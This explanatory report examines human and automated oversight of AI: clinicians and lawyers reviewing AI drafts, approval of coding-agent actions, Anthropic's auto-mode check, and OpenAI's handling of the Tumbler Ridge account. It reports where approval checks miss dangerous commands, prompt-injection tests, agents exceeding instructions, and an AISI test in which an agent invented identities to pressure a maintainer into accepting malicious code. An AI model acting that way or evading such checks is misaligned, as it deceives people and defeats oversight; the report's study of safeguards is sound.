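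Reviewers are also much more likely to find a problem when they are told what kind to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review code containing a security flaw. Telling them to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find the flaw, and a detailed checklist did not significantly improve on that. The code was not AI-generated, but the result supports showing nurses the relevant row of the risk register, such as "weekly medicine written as daily", rather than only asking them to be careful.

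### Invented citations in court filings

The best-documented failures of review outside the laboratory are by lawyers, because judges describe them in public. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material an AI invented, typically citations to nonexistent cases. It listed more than 500 decisions worldwide by November 2025 and has grown since.

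One of them, from the California insurance dispute *Lacey v. State Farm*, shows how such citations can get past two law firms. In 2025, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at the other firm, who used it in the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. The special master, a former judge whom the court had appointed, found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

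When he asked about two of the citations, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that still contained several other AI-generated errors. He wrote that the invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to read them. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

Checking whether a case exists takes a few seconds in a legal database, but these lawyers didn't do it. The people who received the outline apparently assumed that its author had done the research, and their names on the brief made it look as though more people had reviewed it than really had.

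Charlotin's count does not give a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Five hundred failures would be one in 200 if there were 100,000 such filings, but one in 20,000 if there were 10 million. The count also leaves out invented citations that lawyers caught before filing and those that no opponent or judge noticed. A rise in the count could come from worse review, more lawyers using AI, or judges learning to look for invented citations. The database does show that the failure happens repeatedly even when the check is easy and the penalty is public.

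### When adding a person lowers accuracy

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the findings, the combination lost performance on decision tasks and gained on tasks that involved creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own.

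The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, did not show the overall loss, and most of the experiments predate the current generation of models. But later results in medicine are similar. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

In diagnosis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians using a language model with physicians using only conventional resources. The model did not significantly improve the physicians' performance, and it scored higher alone than the physicians who used it. Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this version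 with 70 clinicians. Their average score rose from 75% with conventional resources to 82% or 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. Better design therefore closed most of the gap, but the clinicians still did not improve on the AI.

These results are a fair argument against asking people to second-guess a system that is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics describes the opposite error to automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people override good advice because it comes from a machine. It is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts. A nurse who rewrites correct drafts wastes time and may introduce mistakes.

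These experiments are a weaker argument against review as a safeguard. Most of them score average accuracy on the whole task, and a hospital may accept a slightly lower average if review prevents a few fatal errors. Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks, such as what the patient said on the phone yesterday. It therefore makes sense to give people the checks that they do better than the model, or at least independently of it. For example, a nurse could compare every dosing interval with the prescription rather than reconsider specialist diagnoses on which the model is usually better.

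### Which remedies work

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has the clearest rationale, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who decided first and those who saw the AI's opinion first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

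The two studies are compatible. Everett's AI was usually right and the researchers had not planted errors in its advice, so clinicians who relied on it would generally score well. Seeing a reliable system's answer first can raise average scores while making its rare errors harder to reject. The hospital employs its nurse reviewers to catch those errors, so they should form their own view before seeing the system's answer.

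However, they should not type that view into the model before asking for its opinion. A nurse who asks "I think this can wait until Monday, do you agree?" may get an answer that just repeats her view. In a sample of Everett's cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The model sometimes followed the clinician even though it had been instructed to disregard the earlier answer.

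Explanations have a worse record of helping reviewers spot bad reasoning. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for Xu's laypeople. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a deliberately biased AI that explained its predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not reduce accuracy further than the biased predictions alone, but they did not protect the clinicians either. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

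An explanation may be more useful if it argues for both possible answers. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before questioning it. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did better than the others on questions where the model had been wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. For hard messages, the hospital could similarly ask the model for the best case that a symptom is urgent and the best case that it isn't.

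Links to sources look more promising than explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A link helps only if the reader opens it and the source supports the claim. The lawyers in *Lacey* had citations for everything, but some of the citations were false. For the hospital, the best source is one the model can't invent, such as the prescription shown beside the draft.

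Recent evidence gives some support for showing users confidence ratings for a model's answers, provided that the ratings do not come from the model itself. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, and three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a confidence percentage and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

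That is encouraging, though the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either one could be responsible. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models that learned from similar material may share the same misconceptions. If all three models wrongly approve a draft, the green light could make the nurse less careful than having no light would.

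General warnings take little effort but are clearly not sufficient. Recchia's participants knew that the model made mistakes, and they still did worse than chance on the questions it had got wrong. Because all of them knew this, the study doesn't show how they would have done without the warning. A possible £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect. Specific warnings seem to work better, as with the developers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security problems.

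All of the physicians in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had taken the 20-hour AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect them. Knowledge of the subject probably protects people more than knowledge of AI. Xu, who led the dermatology study, suggests that an expert can judge an explanation against what they already know, whereas a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

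A second reviewer helps less than the hospital might hope, because different people tend to miss the same errors. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 15 of the 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis. Two physicians picked at random from that group would both have missed it 55% of the time (15/20 × 14/19), compared with 75% for one physician. But this assumes that the second reviewer doesn't know a colleague has approved the draft. If the reviewers know about each other, each may leave the checking to the other, as Meta's departments may have done. The hospital would probably do better to have them check different things. For example, a nurse could judge whether the message is urgent while a pharmacist checks the doses.

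### Where review catches errors, and what it costs

Review can work very well. *For the record* cites a study of medical notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer may be able to compare a dictated note with the recording or with their memory of the consultation. Many speech recognition errors also produce phrases that make no sense in context, which are easier to notice than fluent falsehoods.

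*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a smaller example. An audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by a model found one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the error. One error is very little evidence, but review mostly worked as intended in this case, where the physicians had the rest of the patient's record to check the draft against.

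The same audit found six omissions. In those cases, 58% of the notes that the physicians had written by hand left out the same item. The researchers suggest, probably correctly, that the missing details were unimportant. The comparison also suggests that some of the omissions reviewers miss in a draft are ones they would have made in their own writing.

In these successful cases, the reviewer knew the subject and could check the text against something other than the model's output. The nurse can check a dosing instruction this way, but not advice about a headache.

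Reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients takes time, and the drafts may not save much of it. A New York University study found that they cut clinicians' reply time by about 20 seconds, or 7%, which implies that a reply took nearly five minutes without them. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which reports the study, adds that reviewing and editing drafts might offset the gain in the long run. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

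Longer documents take more time to review. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. In Everett's trial, clinicians who formed their own opinion first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. That difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

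A nurse answering a short message would need less time than that to form a view. Still, if reading the message first and checking the prescription add even half a minute to each reply, they more than cancel the 20 seconds the draft saved. The hospital might still want the drafts for other reasons. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 80% of the physicians said the drafts made the work less mentally demanding. But if the hospital's business case depends on faster replies, managers will be under pressure to cut the checks that make the drafts safe.

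## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who approves an AI agent's action has to predict what it will do from only a short description, whereas a nurse who reviews a draft can read every word that the patient will read.

### What an approval request shows

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from software developers, whose agents edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). Before certain steps, the agent pauses and shows the proposed command, perhaps with a file name and a one-line description. The developer can approve it, reject it or, in some tools, let the agent proceed without approval in future.

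The text of a command may reveal very little about its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes a routine command that carries out whatever the project's settings file lists under "clean". The approver sees the same command whether the project's settings delete only files the computer can regenerate or delete the source code and its whole history.

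The nurse could have the same difficulty with the hospital's agent. To judge a request to "update 12 prescriptions" (an invented example), they would need to know what the records contain now, what the agent will write in them, and whether the pharmacy's software will act on the changes before anyone can correct them.

Wu, Chen and colleagues measured how much it helps an approver to see a command's effects instead of predicting them. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same command. The approver was a language model, not a person. When it saw only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the approver a short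 report of what had changed. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 1% of the harmless ones.

When the model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the model was also cautious about the harmless counterparts and still blocked 61.8% of them. A person might use reports of a command's effects differently, but a person who reads only the command also lacks that information.

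### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue makes requests even harder to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of requests. The rate was 97% in a later count. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of requests.

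People's accounts of their own habits are better evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably understate this kind of carelessness.

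In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it only works if a request's wording shows whether it is dangerous.

Careful people also approve agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a deleted database or an exposed password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.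 This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests, but the result gives little reason to think that awareness alone protects people.

Many users turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. A company that adds more requests to make an agent safer may therefore lead users to turn them all off. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only have been tired.

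### Anthropic's comparison of people with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several subscription types. In this mode, a separate language model, rather than the user, approves or blocks riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

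Anthropic supported the change with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

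Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

An obvious response is to use both the check and human approval. In Anthropic's figures, the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people stopped 6 that the check allowed. People stopped 143 commands in total, so both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

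| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the software check stopped 943 commands, which raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%. If the errors of people and software had been independent, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 16, but they stopped only 6. Chance alone would produce a number that low less than 1% of the time, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder than average for people too.

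If the hospital's agent attempted one clearly dangerous change a week (an invented rate) and these percentages applied, the check would stop about 46 of the 52 attempts in a year. A nurse who also clicked through every request would stop one more attempt in a little over three years.

However, that calculation assumes that the nurse sees every request. The testers had to pick out one dangerous command from a stream of routine ones. A nurse who saw only a few doubtful requests, with time to examine each, might add much more protection, but the experiment didn't test that arrangement.

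The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product to defend a decision about it, and the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones the check would have blocked. The number of harmless commands blocked matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval would not have harmed them. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention when an agent works in a controlled environment. Testers who assumed nothing valuable was at risk were right, and they might be more careful with their employer's database.

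Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already dealt with 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue probably explains at least part of the fall, but the published figures can't separate its effect from existing differences between testers. They also can't show whether catching one dangerous command makes a person more alert to the next.

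People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Those who decided on every action stopped nearly 60% of the overreaching ones they saw, approving 96 of 238. They had few requests to read and more than a third were overreaching, and few working developers have such favourable conditions. Anthropic's 13.6% therefore applies to one set of conditions and isn't a general measure of human judgment.

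### Other tests of the automated check

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve each action by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The results also depend on grading by a language model.

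Two outside organisations tested auto mode with Anthropic's cooperation. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used artificial attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in material it read, a technique called prompt injection, and never succeeded. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without the check, so this result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

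Anthropic's earlier engineering article reported a less favorable result, with the check missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the dangerous action but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

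Independent researchers have concentrated on such difficult cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of these were kinds of action that never reached its check, but it also let through 70.3% of those that did. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their harder tasks and don't regard the two figures as contradictory.

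Wu, Chen and colleagues included auto mode in their tests. When the harm was hidden in a tool the command called, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. They used another company's model to make the decisions, so this result doesn't directly measure the product Anthropic sells.

The 89% therefore applies to commands that are clearly dangerous. The check does much worse when the command doesn't reveal its effect or when it is unclear what the user authorised. A person reading the command would also have trouble with a hidden effect, but the user knows what she meant by "clean up", which the check has to infer. Asking her makes more sense when the doubt is about her intentions than when it is about a command's technical effect.

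The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also points out that the check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That precaution does not depend on a person or model recognising a bad command.

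Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that an organisation and its customers depend on. Given a human catch rate of 13.6%, this advice makes sense only if the review differs from routine approval, with a person who knows the system examining a rare and important change instead of clicking through one of many requests. An organisation that follows the advice without changing how its staff review will gain little.

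Defaults matter because many people never change them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by November 2026.

### What the rejection of plans shows

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic cites the contrast as evidence that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, because a plan describes the work in terms the user understands and there are fewer plans than commands.

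But people may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. The developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues intervened when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Someone may also reject a safe plan because it would take too long or because they had a new idea while reading it, and may approve a harmful plan that matches what they wanted. To find out how often people detect dangerous plans, researchers would have to plant some, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

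People can also put a lot of effort into checking and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants who oversaw agents ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Approving a plan can also give false reassurance about what follows. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that some experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Confirming the agent's progress at points during a task may be a compromise. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which the 48 participants preferred this to confirming only at the end.

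When people do reject something, they need a way to tell the agent how much they are rejecting. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If a nurse refuses a dose change because the agent should never alter doses, but answers only "no", the agent may propose another dose change for the next patient.

### Redesigning approval or automating it

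Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is how companies design agents. Developers measure an agent by its speed and accuracy and leave oversight to the user, who is also trying to get a job done. The user must follow the agent's plans, its choice of tools and many intermediate results, and judge each request as an expert would. Mitchell and colleagues believe this work wears users down, and they want developers to give users' needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

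Their proposals include asking approvers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and asking them questions at critical moments, such as what assumption the approval depends on. They would also group related changes for review, limit what the agent may do without permission, and have overseers work in shifts with breaks. The approver would be someone who does not benefit from the approval, so the hospital would not give the job to a manager whose budget depends on the time the agent saves.

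Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce that kind of output. They present this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in deployed agents.

The case for automated approval starts from much the same diagnosis, which is that people tire. Software doesn't, and it can also check actions faster than any person could. Automated checks may be the only safeguard that busy users will tolerate, since so many of them switch approval requests off. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

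Anthropic's experiment tested people under the kind of design that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. The results support their diagnosis but don't show whether their remedies would work, so the dispute remains unsettled. The remedies come mostly from research in other fields, and their paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who wrote rules for the agent before the simulated day began blocked less of its overreach than those who decided on every action, by 25 percentage points in the initial sample. According to Salerno and colleagues, the participants who wrote rules had set most of them to "ask", which sent the decision back to themselves later. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests. Writing rules in advance evidently doesn't help much if the rules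 only postpone the decision.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's figures cover single sessions, so they don't measure the effect of a year of practice.

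The two positions overlap in practice, since both sides want people to see fewer requests and Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks. They differ more over what happens to the decisions that remain. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user, who may not have paid attention for an hour, then has to take over an agent that has repeatedly run into trouble. Bainbridge described this takeover problem in factories. Before deciding anything, the user would need a clear account of what the agent had been trying to do.

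On present evidence, an automated check should review the stream of routine actions, because people do this badly. The case for replacing a well-informed person who makes a few important decisions is weaker, because nobody has yet shown how the two compare at that task.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a person stopped an AI agent from adding malicious code to a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused it.

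AISI gave the agents internet access and tested them with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. The agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of "human vigilance" rather than a reliable technical barrier.

The maintainer's position differed from that of a user clicking through permissions. The proposed change came from outside and would not affect the project until the maintainer accepted it. The maintainer presumably knew the code well and didn't need the change to finish a task. These circumstances probably helped, though one case isn't enough to tell which of them mattered. It also isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers catch malicious changes, because the ones they accept might never be discovered. A tired or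 less suspicious maintainer might have accepted the change in this case.

### What to show and when to ask

An approver should first see what will change. For the hospital's agent, that means the old and new instructions, the number of patients affected, and anything that will leave the hospital. Where possible, the software should get this information from a trial run on a copy of the records. A trial run cannot safely send real messages, because nobody can take them back, and a tool may behave differently the next time. The approval request should identify any effects that the trial could not test.

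The approver also needs to know whether staff can undo the action, and for how long. Renewing the wrong prescription may be easy to reverse until the pharmacy dispenses it, after which a button labelled "undo" would be misleading.

An approval request should also show how the action relates to the user's instructions. In an example from Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. In a useful request, the agent would have said that it had guessed which job the user meant.

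The agent's own justification should appear last in an approval request, if at all. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated check so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision, and found that the check performed worse when it was given both the messages and the results of earlier actions. The studies of medical advice showed that fluent explanations can sway people too.

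Only some actions should require approval. The developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible before they would grant more autonomy, and those qualities are a reasonable basis for deciding. Anthropic's list of actions to block by default adds some specific warning signs, including permanent deletion, sending internal data outside, weakening security controls and changing things that belong to other people. For the hospital's invented agent, the rules might look like this:

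| Proposed action | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Look up a patient's prescriptions | The agent proceeds, and the software keeps a log |
| Prepare a renewal without submitting it | The agent proceeds, and a nurse reviews related renewals together |
| Change a prescription | A nurse approves each change after comparing the old and new instructions |
| Choose between two patients with the same name | The agent stops and asks which one the nurse meant |
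| Switch off a safety warning or send records to an unapproved service | The software blocks it, and nobody can approve it from a request |

The last row matters because an approval request is a poor safeguard against something that should never happen. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrative control. If those are firm rules, the software should enforce them, since a person who sees the request often enough may eventually click "approve". Anthropic similarly designed its check never to let an agent send code or secrets to outside services. Users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

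The hospital should also count how many requests each nurse receives. If a nurse still receives 50 in a shift under these rules, it would be better to reduce what the agent can do, or to have it prepare the changes for the pharmacist to make.

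## Watching for danger after release and deciding when to act

Reviewers can stop only the errors they recognise in time, so staff must also watch what happens once a model is in use. At the hospital, the first sign of a missed error might be a message from a patient on methotrexate who has mouth ulcers, one of the warning signs in the risk register. A nurse would have to connect it with a reply the hospital sent two weeks earlier. Staff would then phone the patient, and the chief pharmacist would stop the model from drafting replies about medicines.

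The hospital knows its patients and can phone them, but a company that runs a public chatbot has to find a few dangerous conversations among those of millions of users it knows very little about.

### From an automated flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles potential violence. Software scans what users write and how they behave. When it flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the material in context, including earlier exchanges. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user for breaking the rules, or escalate the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal bans.

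A company can also warn a user, change the model or withdraw it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new kind of warning (Kumari, *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*). In October, it had announced changes to how ChatGPT discusses violence (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

| Action | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
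| Warn the user | ChatGPT removes a conversation that sexualises children, explains the harm and suspends the user for 24 hours | A determined user can wait a day |
| Ban the user | OpenAI disables the account and looks for others that belong to the same person | The person may open a new account that the company doesn't recognise |
| Tell the police | OpenAI reports a user who seems about to hurt someone | An innocent person may face an investigation |
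| Change the model | ChatGPT gives everyone less detail about past mass attacks | Historians and reporters lose the detail too |
| Withdraw the model | OpenAI took back its GPT-4o update | Harm that has already happened remains |

Human reviewers see only what the software flags. OpenAI says that, for child sexual abuse, its human experts review material only after a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) has flagged it. A chatbot company could sample unflagged conversations, as the hospital can sample unflagged drafts, but its staff would be reading the private conversations of people nobody suspects of anything.

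### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later.

The company's internal discussions about the account are in dispute. Lawsuits by victims and witnesses claim that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team then recommended giving the chats to the police, and that the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The suits say that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, which leaves open whether someone else overruled the team.

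OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. It said the account did not meet its threshold for doing so because the company had not identified "credible or imminent planning" of real violence, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users did not detect.

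On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, killed five students and an educational assistant, and shot herself. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after the authorities had named her, and then passed it to the police.

Just over two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers that it had since made its criteria for referring users to law enforcement more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new criteria, it said, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement".

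The evidence for these claims varies in strength. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, the *Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI failed to tell the police, and is also the source for the description of the messages.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" and did not alert the police before the shooting | OpenAI confirms it |
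| Van Rootselaar used a second account that OpenAI's detection system missed | OpenAI confirms it |
| The messages included references to gun violence | The *Wall Street Journal* reported it |
| The safety team recommended a referral and leaders vetoed it | The lawsuits allege it |
| ChatGPT helped to plan the attack | The lawsuits allege it |

The public can't check the last three claims against the conversations. OpenAI has given the conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but has not published them, according to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026).

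### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Hindsight bias makes the warning look clearer now than it did in June 2025. Many people write violent things to a chatbot, as fiction or in anger, and never hurt anyone. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the attack was probably not imminent in the ordinary sense when the reviewers read the messages. Van Rootselaar may not have had a plan yet.

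But OpenAI took the messages seriously enough to ban her. It seems that nobody could have predicted a shooting at that school on that day, but that a careful reviewer could have expected this user to be dangerous. If the lawsuits are right about the safety team, its members did foresee this danger.

OpenAI's statement about its revised criteria partly supports this conclusion. The company wrote in its letter that it had changed them "several months ago", which suggests that it did so before the shooting, though it did not tell Global News the date. If so, the new criteria were not a reaction to this attack. But whoever decided in February that the new criteria covered Van Rootselaar's account already knew what she had done. A reviewer applying the same flexible wording without that knowledge might have decided differently.

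If OpenAI did change its referral criteria before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence to see whether any now qualified. Any organisation that lowers its threshold should do this, because some of the people whose cases it closed under the old threshold are still at large.

Marc Miller, the Canadian minister responsible for new legislation on chatbots, said OpenAI had "made an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. What the error was depends on which account is true. If the reviewers correctly applied a threshold that was too strict, the people who wrote it were at fault, and more careful reviewers would not have helped. If leaders overruled a team that had recognised the danger, who had the authority to decide mattered more than the threshold.

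David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the shooting "could have been prevented". That is possible, but even a prompt referral would have stopped the attack only if the police had acted on it effectively, and nobody can know what they would have done.

### The lawsuits

The courts may eventually show what happened inside OpenAI. Families and victims filed seven suits against the company in California in April 2026, and students and staff from the school filed 30 more at the beginning of September. The new plaintiffs want damages and all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to tell the police, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

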